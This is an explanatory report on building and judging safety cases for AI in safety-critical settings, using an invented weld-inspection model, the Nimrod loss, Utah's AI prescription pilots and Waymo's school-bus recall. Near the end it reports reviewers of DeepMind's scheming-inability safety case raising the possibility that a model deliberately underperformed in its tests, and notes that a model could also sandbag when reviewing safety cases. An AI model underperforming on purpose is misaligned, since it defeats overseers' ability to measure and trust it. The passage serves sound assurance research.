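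Time is the easiest part of human oversight to test. If an alarm gives an operator 20 seconds to prevent an accident, the assessor can measure how long operators take to notice it, understand the problem and act. The trial should include an operator who has been watching a normal screen for several hours, because ONR lists attention, fatigue and urgent handovers among the problems of human oversight.

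Workload can undermine a person's judgement even when there is no emergency. In the earlier figures for use B, the model flags 480 of every 10,000 welds at the company's setting and 1,790 at the more cautious one. If each second examination takes ten minutes, the cautious setting increases the work from 80 hours to nearly 300. If the plant still allows 80 hours, the examiner has less than three minutes for each weld, and the plant's safety case can't use results from a trial that allowed examiners ten minutes.

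The person also needs the knowledge to disagree with the AI. Adelard says operators should in a sense be able to do the task themselves, or with conventional tools. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because current models can't give a meaningful account of why they produced an answer. It may even make a wrong answer more convincing.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence points against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in an experiment with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. For each X-ray, they saw a suggested rating that they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

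| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The percentages may not apply to a hospital, because real products may be wrong less often than these suggestions were and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. But the experiment is strong evidence against assuming that a qualified person will correct an AI system's mistakes.

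Use A has some protection because the inspector records a verdict before seeing the model's, and so can't copy it, but the inspector may still become less careful. The real proposal that ONR discussed with Rolls-Royce Submarines offers less, because a radiographer would review only a sample of the images the AI had cleared. If the sample were one image in 20, the radiographer would see only about 5% of the missed defects. Sampling would help the company estimate how often the AI misses defects, but it would stop very few of those defects from entering service.

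People may also lose the skill the safety case depends on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. The result is still a reason for the weld plant to test its inspectors without the model every year.

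ONR considers skill loss particularly important where people make the final decision or have to take over when the AI is unavailable. Both conditions apply to use A. If the model breaks down for a week and the inspectors have lost enough skill that they miss 10 defects in 100 instead of 5, the plant can't meet its target by going back to its old procedure.

### ONR's two findings of 2026

In April 2026, ONR summarised its latest commissioned research, which includes both Adelard reports. Research had so far found no suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI where its failure would have significant consequences. But the research also found that AI could work successfully in many nuclear applications if operators combined it with other technology. ONR added that it saw signs that suitable architecture might make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some uses.

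These findings are compatible because they concern different claims. The owner of the pressure vessel may be able to show that the cutout will prevent damage, even though nobody can show that the AI will always control the heater properly. If the AI had to prevent the damage, the first finding would apply and the owner would have no accepted way to show that it would do so.

ONR discussed the weld and waste proposals with industry and found no fundamental reason they would be incompatible with existing regulation. But it had limited information and did not determine whether the finished systems could meet safety requirements.

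Adelard offers a rough way to tell which uses will be hardest to justify. It rates the risk by how much a failure would affect safety and whether a conventional monitor or a person would notice it. A failure with a significant effect rates as medium if it is detectable and high if it is not. Use B would rate as high if a burst pipe could disable a reactor's safety system, because a missed crack is so hard to detect. Adelard thinks using AI may not be feasible at all in some safety-critical applications.

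Adelard's route map puts the first approvals, for uses that need only low reliability, in a phase lasting one to five years. Justifying AI in critical systems, such as those in control rooms, comes in a phase lasting three to ten years. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the British nuclear industry was still in the early stages of the research that comes before both phases.

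## Judging whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim

Suppose the company trains a new version of its weld model for use B, in which no inspector reads the images. The plant tests it on 60 known defects, and the model catches all of them. (All figures in the weld example are invented.) The plant would need to test 299 defects without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1 in 100, so 60 are too few. The test still provides some evidence, and an assessor can estimate how much by working out how often a worse model would also catch all 60.

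### Comparing the claim with its rivals

A model that misses 1% of defects catches 60 in a row with probability 0.99^60, or about 0.55. The probability falls to about 0.30 for a model that misses 2% and 0.05 for one that misses 5%. A perfect score on 60 defects is therefore strong evidence against a miss rate of 5% but only weak evidence against 2%.

The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

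> likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the rival is true

The likelihood ratio is about 12 for a miss rate of 1% compared with a rival of 5%, and 1.8 compared with a rival of 2%. A ratio of 1 would mean that the evidence was equally likely under both rates and so could not help in choosing between them.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe several related measures. One, which Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed in 1952, uses the same two probabilities but divides their difference by their sum:

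> Kemeny-Oppenheim measure = (P₁ − P₂) ÷ (P₁ + P₂)

Here P₁ is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P₂ is its probability if the rival is true. The measure is 1 if the evidence could not have occurred under the rival, 0 if the evidence doesn't distinguish the two, and −1 if it could not have occurred under the claim. The table gives its value for three possible results of the weld test.

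| Misses in 60 defects | Probability if the miss rate is 1% | If 2% | If 5% | Measure, 1% against 2% | Measure, 1% against 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| Three | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.64 | −0.85 |

With one miss, the evidence slightly favours 2%. With three, it favours 5% about as strongly as a perfect score counts against 5%.

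The choice of rival can distort the result. If the company compared its claim with a miss rate of 20%, the perfect score would give a likelihood ratio of about 360,000, but nobody had suggested the model was that bad. Bloomfield and Rushby compare a claim with its negation, which here is that the model misses more than 1 in 100. That includes models that barely fail and models that are useless, so the assessor still has to decide which are plausible. For the plant, the rivals that matter are dangerous miss rates above the limit that are still close enough to it to be believable.

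A claim can also remain probably false despite strong evidence for it. Suppose the assessor initially considers miss rates of 1% and 5% equally likely. After the perfect score, the odds are 12 to 1 in favour of 1%, or a probability of 92%. But if earlier versions of the model had made 5% seem twenty times as likely as 1% before the test, the odds would end at 12 to 20, and the probability that the miss rate is 1% would be only about 37%. Conversely, an assessor who was nearly certain before the test will be nearly certain after it, even if the test added almost nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore judge the weight of evidence separately from the resulting confidence in the claim.

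They also advise looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. Once the model has caught 60 defects from one batch of images, catching another 60 from that batch would not be surprising. Images from the plant's own X-ray set would be a better test, because a model that had learned some quirk of the first batch would probably do badly on them.

One example dates from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armour on the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the count left out every plane that had been shot down. Planes with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the engines needed the armour. A weld plant would make the same mistake if it tested a model only on defects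 its inspectors had found.

These measures require probabilities that are often guesses. Probabilities for claims about software design or human behaviour are harder to calculate than those for 60 welds. Bloomfield and Rushby don't want assessors to use a particular score as a rigid pass mark, and they accept informal judgements as long as the assessor considers the opposing claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed a safety case for one of Google DeepMind's models. Two of the reviewers graded the evidence in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They found that grading made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the grades themselves were not directly useful. For most safety cases, this closer examination is probably the realistic benefit of grading.

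### Raising and answering doubts

The perfect score supports the claim only if neither the test nor the argument built on it is flawed. A defeater is a specific reason why either might be flawed. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's strict method for writing assurance cases, includes defeaters in the case itself. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out the rules for using them.

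Anyone who doubts part of the argument attaches a note to that part on the diagram. The note can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody investigates, the software treats the claim at that point as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. The team then restates the doubt as a specific statement and gathers evidence for or against it.

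If the doubt, or defeater, is justified, the team has to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept. If the defeater is not justified, the team records why and keeps the defeater and the answer on file, so the next reviewer with the same doubt can find them.

A justified doubt normally makes a claim unsupported rather than false. If the plant loses its test records, it no longer has grounds to say that the model meets the target, but the model may still meet it.

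Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that the team has considered the credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This standard doesn't require certainty, and it gives the team a stopping point. But it depends on somebody thinking of the right doubts, so a team with little imagination will stop too early.

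### A defeater worked through

All the plant's new pipes are carbon steel, but the main steam line is made of a stronger grade than the rest. The assessor checks the 60 test welds against the steelmaker's certificates and finds that all of them were made in the ordinary grade. The defeater is that the test doesn't show how well the model finds defects in the steam line.

The company replies that both grades are almost entirely iron and absorb X-rays alike, so a crack of a given size looks the same in either. This reply is a defeater of the assessor's defeater. It is true, but stronger steels are more prone to fine cracks that hydrogen causes after welding, sometimes days later, and these can be very hard to see on a radiograph. The assessor's defeater therefore still holds, and the claim is unsupported for the steam line.

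The plant has three ways out:

- **Narrow the claim.** It could use the model only on the ordinary steel and inspect the steam line by ultrasound. The software would then have to reject images from the steam line.
- **Test again.** It could test the model on known defects in the stronger steel.
- **Withdraw the claim.** It would have to do this if it couldn't find enough defects for a new test and its records didn't show which welds were in which steel.

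Suppose the plant obtains 60 defective welds in the stronger steel, and the model misses 3 of them. That result is about 12 times as likely at a miss rate of 5% as at 1%. The plant narrows its claim to the ordinary steel, changes the software, and records both changes next to the defeater.

The one remaining doubt is that the pipe records may give the wrong steel for 2 welds in every 10,000. If 3% of those welds are defective and the model misses every defect in them, they add 0.06 missed defects per 10,000 welds, where the limit is 3. The plant can accept this as a residual doubt, meaning a known weakness too small to change the decision.

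Assessors need to count the residual doubts as well as judge each one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings from a program that checks software, where a reviewer has to decide whether each warning matters. The reviewer might be wrong about any of them, so ten such judgements might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

Answering the defeater has not strengthened the original test. The plant still has results for only 60 defects in the ordinary steel, and finding all 60 is weak evidence against a miss rate of 2%.

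### How doubts add up

For use B, suppose the plant's claim now depends on four subclaims:

1. The model flags at least 99 in 100 of the defects visible in its images.
2. Every rejectable defect is visible.
3. The second examination confirms every flagged defect.
4. The plant releases no weld without a completed reading.

The plant needs all four, and the assessor is 95% sure of each. As in the earlier example with three subclaims, the doubts may add up, here to 20%, so the assessor is guaranteed only 80% confidence in the claim above them. The confidence could be as high as 95%, but only if all four doubts have the same source, such as a worry that somebody falsified the records. To guarantee 95% confidence in the claim, the assessor would have to be 98.75% sure of each of the four.

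Real arguments have many more parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a fragment of an argument that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case, and one to shut the model down. The fragment has seven parts: the three steps, a side-claim for each, and another side-claim linking the steps to the seven-day limit. For 95% confidence in the fragment, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in every part. With illustrative figures of 48%, 81% and 56% for the three steps, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

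### The objection to numerical confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway tested 12 methods of calculating confidence. They changed a few of the inputs in examples that the methods' inventors had published, and found that many of the methods then gave answers that didn't make sense.

In one example, a system is judged safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list, so the argument depends on the list being complete. When confidence that the list was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.01%, the method's calculated confidence that the system was safe dropped only from about 90% to 86%. Other methods averaged confidence across the subclaims, so one very weak subclaim among 19 strong ones could have little effect on the result.

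Graydon and Holloway also object that inventors usually support a method with an example in which the answer looks plausible, instead of testing it in a controlled experiment or against past cases. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply with a new method. They no longer recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences for general use, because both ignore the reason a claim has several subclaims. The table shows how much that reason matters for three subclaims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

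| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may or may not overlap | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim by independent means | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

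They also calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. A safety case with 0.01% confidence in its hazard list would fail that review, so nobody would calculate a figure. If somebody did, the method would multiply by 0.01% and give a suitably low result. This answers the hazard-list example well, and the soundness review should also catch the one weak subclaim among 19 strong ones.

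The new method can still give odd answers. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are different enough, and get 89.5%. Adding the second piece of supporting evidence therefore lowers an engineer's confidence from the 95% that testing alone gave, though the error is at least on the cautious side.

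Averaging can instead overstate confidence. Another example divides the risk among two hazards and a remainder, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, and the weighted average is 90.5%. That figure is best read as the share of the concern that the evidence has removed, since the chance that all three subclaims are true could be as low as 65%. At the weld plant, averaging four subclaims at 95% would give 95%, even though a failure in any one of them could put defective welds into service. The method doesn't call for averaging there, but an author who wants a high figure could still choose it.

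Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials disagreed about what it meant for the plan to have a "fair chance", and Bloomfield and Rushby say this contributed to the failure. But they also cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers trusted a numerical risk estimate over engineers' worries about how seals would behave in the cold. These calculations are best used to find which doubt matters most, for example by changing one figure and seeing how much the total changes. Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on worked examples, so Graydon and Holloway's demand for experiments has still not been met, and a total of 95% is not a reason to approve a system.

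### Confirmation bias and the loss of a Nimrod

All these methods depend on people who are willing to find fault with the claim. But a team that has to argue that its system is safe has a reason to look for evidence that it is. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

For *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right the first time they announced an answer. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but breaks the guessed one.

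In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The danger had been present for decades. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, but Haddon-Cave found that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

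The people preparing the Nimrod safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A fleet that loses an aircraft to a particular fault once every 50 years on average has a better than even chance of going 30 years without such a loss. BAE Systems also left many hazards unresolved in the safety case without making clear to its customer how many.

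Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that confirmation bias is a weakness of safety cases in general, because people told to argue that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

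There is little direct evidence of how well reviewers catch flaws that authors miss. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found faulty reasoning in real safety arguments. This shows that flaws can survive into finished documents, but not what share of them a typical reviewer would notice. Measuring that share would require planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many of them reviewers find, much as the weld plant hides known defects among the flagged welds.

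### Countercases and outside review

Supporters of safety cases can accept most of Leveson's criticism and build the search for faults into the method. Under Assurance 2.0, each of the Nimrod's unresolved hazards would have been a defeater, and the top claim would have stayed unsupported until somebody dealt with them all. That would have made the gaps harder to overlook, if the people writing the safety case recorded them honestly.

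A more thorough approach is to start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this eliminative argumentation and cite its use for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from damage. People writing a safety case this way look for reasons the system might be unsafe, but they can still run out of ideas or dismiss a good objection because a deadline is close.

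Another approach is to have outsiders write a countercase, an organised argument that the safety case fails. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did this, following Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They then worked out for themselves how the model might cause severe harm, looked for counterexamples to the main premises, and developed their three most promising objections into countercases. The first objection was that tests of a model's behaviour can't by themselves justify such a high-stakes decision, the second that the case relied too much on human oversight, and the third that it lacked evidence about the company's processes and organisation.

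The reviewers got their most concrete result by searching for counterexamples. In the safety case, the conclusion that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm was based on the assumption that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause it. The reviewers pointed to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without anyone needing to hide anything. The crash shows that a single harmful change can get past ordinary controls, but because it was an accident, it doesn't show that a saboteur would succeed.

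Outside reviewers have biases too. A team that sets out to reject a safety case will nearly always find something wrong, and a successful countercase shows that the argument is inadequate, not that the system is dangerous. These reviewers also applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document for one or meant it only as research. They had little contact with the company, so documents they never saw may have addressed some of the gaps they found.

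Independence does not guarantee a good review either. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised it for failing to do that job properly. The DeepMind reviewers had time, a method and an instruction to look for faults, all of which a regulator could require.

### Language models as writers and reviewers

A large safety case can run to hundreds of pages, so engineers have begun using language models to help. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) quote an AI roadmap from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, which suggests that software could generate certification documents automatically. The two NASA researchers set out to see "whether there was any science behind the buzz". Graydon's earlier objection to confidence calculations also applies here. A plausible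 sample shows only that a model can write plausible arguments, and a missing side-claim may be harder to notice in a fluent argument than in a clumsy one.

People also learn from writing the case. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, acknowledges that engineers may produce good cases because they struggle. At the weld plant, someone who has to explain why the test welds resemble the plant's pipes may check the steelmaker's certificates, but perhaps nobody will check them if a model writes the explanation.

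Using language models for narrower tasks carries less risk. Bloomfield and Rushby have taken part in experiments in which models such as ChatGPT restate each claim as an object, a property and an environment, so that a conventional logic program can analyse the claims. A person can check each restated claim against the original, and the program follows fixed rules.

Language models may be most useful for raising doubts. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes practical experience of using them to generate defeaters. A reviewer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a few minutes, whereas a good one may expose a flaw that the whole team missed. As in use A of the weld model, the language model acts as a second reader, and the figure that matters is how many of the flaws missed by people it finds. In an invented example, a safety case contains 20 planted flaws, of which human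 reviewers find 12 and a model finds 14. If the model finds 7 of the 8 that people missed, the two together find 19, but if it finds only 2 of those 8, they find 14 and the model has added little.

Such a trial would also have to count false alarms, since the 14 real doubts could be hard to find in a list of 500. Researchers would need to repeat it for each new model. Models in late 2026 are far more capable than those available to researchers in early 2025, so the older results may understate what models can now find.

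One of the DeepMind reviewers' objections was that the safety case offered no proof that the model had not underperformed on purpose in its tests. A model could also underperform on purpose when it reviews a safety case. An assessor who relies on a model's review therefore needs evidence that the model made a full effort, as well as evidence of its capability. An empty list of defeaters isn't evidence of full effort.

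## Approving the use and keeping the claim true

An assessor can report how well the evidence supports a claim, but somebody has to decide whether the system goes into use. The weld plant makes that decision itself, as duty holder. Elsewhere, a regulator or a government office may make it. Whoever decides can accept the claim, accept it with restrictions, permit the use in stages, or refuse.

### Four possible decisions

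Acceptance is right when the evidence meets the target and the remaining doubts are too small to matter. Restrictions are right when the claim holds for only part of the intended use. The plant has already imposed one by limiting the model to ordinary steel and making the software reject images from the steam line.

A refusal can mean two things. The model missed 3 of 60 defects in the stronger steel, which counts against the claim, so the company needs a better model. In ordinary steel it caught all 60, but the plant needs 299 to support the claim for use B. There the company may only need a longer test. (All figures in the weld example are invented.)

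The plant could run that longer test as the first stage of a staged approval. The model would read every image, but the plant would still rely on inspectors and ultrasound to decide which welds to release. The plant would encounter 299 defects in about 10,000 welds.

During this stage nobody's safety depends on the model, so the plant doesn't yet have to show how often the model misses defects. It must show this before the next stage, when the model releases welds alone. Each stage has its own top claim, and the plant should write down in advance what result would stop it from moving on, which in this stage is a single missed defect.

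ONR favours a similar approach. It thinks operators who are very unsure how reliable an AI component is should generally start with stricter controls, and may relax some once experience shows that they are unnecessarily onerous. Operators may have to plan for this when they design the plant. For example, if the weld plant scraps its ultrasound equipment as soon as it installs the model, it can't return to the first stage.

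### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a staged trial of AI that prescribes acne treatments, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The company Nolla Health owns the system, which examines photographs of a patient's face and basic health information, then chooses from a list of preapproved treatments.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system treats only adults, prescribes only treatments applied to the skin, and doesn't cover severe acne. These limits reduce the harm one wrong prescription can do, which matters most at the start, when the error rate is least certain.

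The trial has three stages. The last column of the table applies the zero-failure formula to each.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | What a record with no errors would support, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it | An error rate below about 3% |
| 2 | About 500 more | Review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them | Below about 0.6% |
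| 3 | The rest, until October 2027 | Review a sample each week | Depends on the size of the sample |

As in the weld tests, the formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble later ones. Here it also assumes that the software stays the same and that the reviewing physician notices every error. In stage 1, physicians start from the AI's recommendation, and in the mammography experiment even very experienced radiologists usually chose a wrong rating when the suggested one was wrong.

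A hundred patients may also include nobody with an unusual problem. If 1 patient in 200 (an invented figure) had a condition that made the usual treatment unsafe, there would be a 61% chance that stage 1 included no such patient.

A record with no errors may be unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients would be under 2%. With 4 disagreements in 100 patients, the data would show only that the disagreement rate is below about 9%. Many disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion about creams, so somebody has to define in advance which ones count as errors and how many errors are too many.

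KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, who cites more than 10,000 cases tested beforehand. Those cases are far better evidence about common errors than the first 100 patients, if clinicians judged the cases independently. The live stages can show other things, such as whether patients take usable photographs and whether the treatment works. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician.

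Stage 3 can detect a large deterioration but would be slow to detect a small one. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate has risen to 2%. They would have a one in three chance of seeing an error in any one week, and would need about eight weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with its partners, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), expressly denies that the state is endorsing or approving the technology, though news reports call this an approval. The state relaxes certain rules for twelve months, and only for the proposed service. All parties must sign any change to the proposal, and the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Utah has therefore agreed to a trial without accepting a claim that the system is safe. It also can't waive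 federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

Utah had already faced opposition to an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. According to Healthesystems, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients beforehand and for the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged the AI office to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy May 13 2026* (2026) that human review in such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

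Staged approval is meant to work that way, so this isn't a flaw in itself. The objection is much stronger if a pilot moves to the next stage because it has reached a set number of patients, regardless of what happened to them.

### Driverless cars and the EU's AI Act

No American federal agency approves a driverless car's software before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, some states require permits, and the road safety agency NHTSA steps in if a defect appears. The decision to release a new version therefore rests largely with the company.

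*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 paper from Waymo, describes the company's criteria for a new release. They include cybersecurity, tests of how well the car avoids collisions, the predicted risk of collisions, and the company's ability to deal with problems in the field. Outsiders can use the paper to look for gaps in the criteria, but they can't check whether a particular release met them without the thresholds and results, which the paper doesn't provide.

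The UN's draft regulation on automated driving would require more outside scrutiny. A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer must write a safety case and run a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk. Assessors audit the management system, examine the safety case, and check its claims with tests on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems. In countries that use type approval, such as Britain, Japan and the EU's members, an authority must approve the vehicle before it goes on sale.

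The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market or into service. High-risk systems include safety components in electricity, gas and water supply, and AI in many medical devices. The provider has to show that the system meets requirements for risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For critical infrastructure the provider does this assessment itself, while AI in a medical device goes through the existing procedure for the device, which often involves an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in the original one. The amendments known as the digital omnibus move the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.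 The Act doesn't require a safety case, so a provider can meet each requirement without arguing that meeting them all makes the system safe enough.

### Watching the subclaims

Approval rests on evidence gathered before the decision, but the system or its surroundings may change afterwards. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make maintaining assurance a separate phase of their framework for the US Defense Department. A system keeps its assured status only while someone continues the assurance work, which includes repeating the validation at intervals or after particular events.

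The most useful measurements are tied to a subclaim and have a limit that shows when the subclaim may no longer hold. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, calls these safety performance indicators. For the weld plant, 99.8% system availability isn't a safety performance indicator, because the model could be available all year and miss every crack.

The plant might start by counting the welds the model flags each week. At its original setting the model flagged 480 welds in 10,000, so in a week of 500 welds it should flag about 24. If nothing has changed, it will flag fewer than 12 only about once in eight years. A week with 9 flags is a strong sign of drift, a gradual or sudden change in the model's inputs or behaviour. The cause could be a weakening X-ray tube or a new welder who makes fewer defects.

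The same count would not reveal a more dangerous change. If the model stopped recognising one type of crack that made up a tenth of the defects, the weekly average would fall only from 24 to about 23. To detect that, the plant has to add images of known defects, including several of each important type, to the images the model checks and count how many of them the model flags.

Incident reports can reveal problems that no indicator was designed to measure. They should cover near misses, because learning the miss rate only from burst pipes would be slow and harmful. If an ultrasound check finds a crack in a weld that the second examiner cleared, the subclaim that the examiner confirms every flagged defect is false, even though nobody has been hurt. Each report should list the subclaims it is relevant to. Otherwise, it may be filed without anyone comparing it with the safety case.

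### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. A safety case for a driverless car therefore needs a subclaim that the car will stop and wait, and the behavior of Waymo's cars was evidence against that subclaim.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall, which for software means formally reporting a defect and updating the cars. It told NHTSA that it had finished the update on 17 November. According to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026), the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

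The defect could cause a car to slow or stop and then pass a school bus, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A test that checked only whether the car stopped could therefore have missed the defect.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

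NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and its statement is weaker than it sounds. A fleet could have 10 violations in the two months before an update and 15 in the twelve months after it. Most of the violations would then have come after the update, even though the monthly rate fell by three-quarters. But if NHTSA has counted the later incidents correctly, they do refute a claim that the update eliminated the problem.

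Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A citation depends on somebody seeing the violation and reporting it, and schools close for the summer. Better evidence would be the number of stopped school buses the cars met each month and the number they passed illegally. Waymo could probably get both numbers from its cars' recordings.

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't establish that its cars are safe either. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the incidents it covers would not appear in crash statistics. A car can have an excellent overall record and still be unsafe in one situation that involves children.

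### A new X-ray detector

The plant's detector panel wears out, and the maker no longer sells it. The replacement produces sharper images with different contrast. The model is unchanged, but the plant has to work out which parts of its safety case for use A still hold.

| Subclaim | Effect of the new detector | What the plant does |
|---|---|---|
| The installed model is the one the company tested | None | Nothing |
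| The test images match the plant's equipment | Now false | Collects images of known defects with the new panel |
| Every rejectable defect is visible in the image | Uncertain, perhaps better than before | Compares a sample of images with ultrasound |
| Inspectors miss no more than 5 in 100 defects | Uncertain, because they have to get used to the new images | Tests them after a period of practice |
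| The model flags at least 80% of the defects inspectors miss | Uncertain twice over, because the inspectors may now miss different defects | Repeats the test |
| The second examination confirms every flagged defect | Unchanged unless false alarms increase and leave less time for each weld | Watches the number of flags |
| The plant releases no weld without a completed reading | Uncertain if the file format is new | Tries readable, damaged and empty files |

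Until the plant has done this work, its top claim is unsupported for images from the new panel. The plant could keep using the model if it also inspected every weld by ultrasound, as in the first stage of a staged approval.

The plant can save some effort by X-raying the same 60 known defects with both panels. If the model gives the same verdict on all 60 pairs, the plant can be 95% confident that changing the panel alters fewer than 1 verdict in 20 on defects like these. This result is useful for the 80% requirement in use A, provided the 60 include the faint defects that inspectors tend to miss. It is far too weak for use B, where the model is allowed to miss at most 1 defect in 100.

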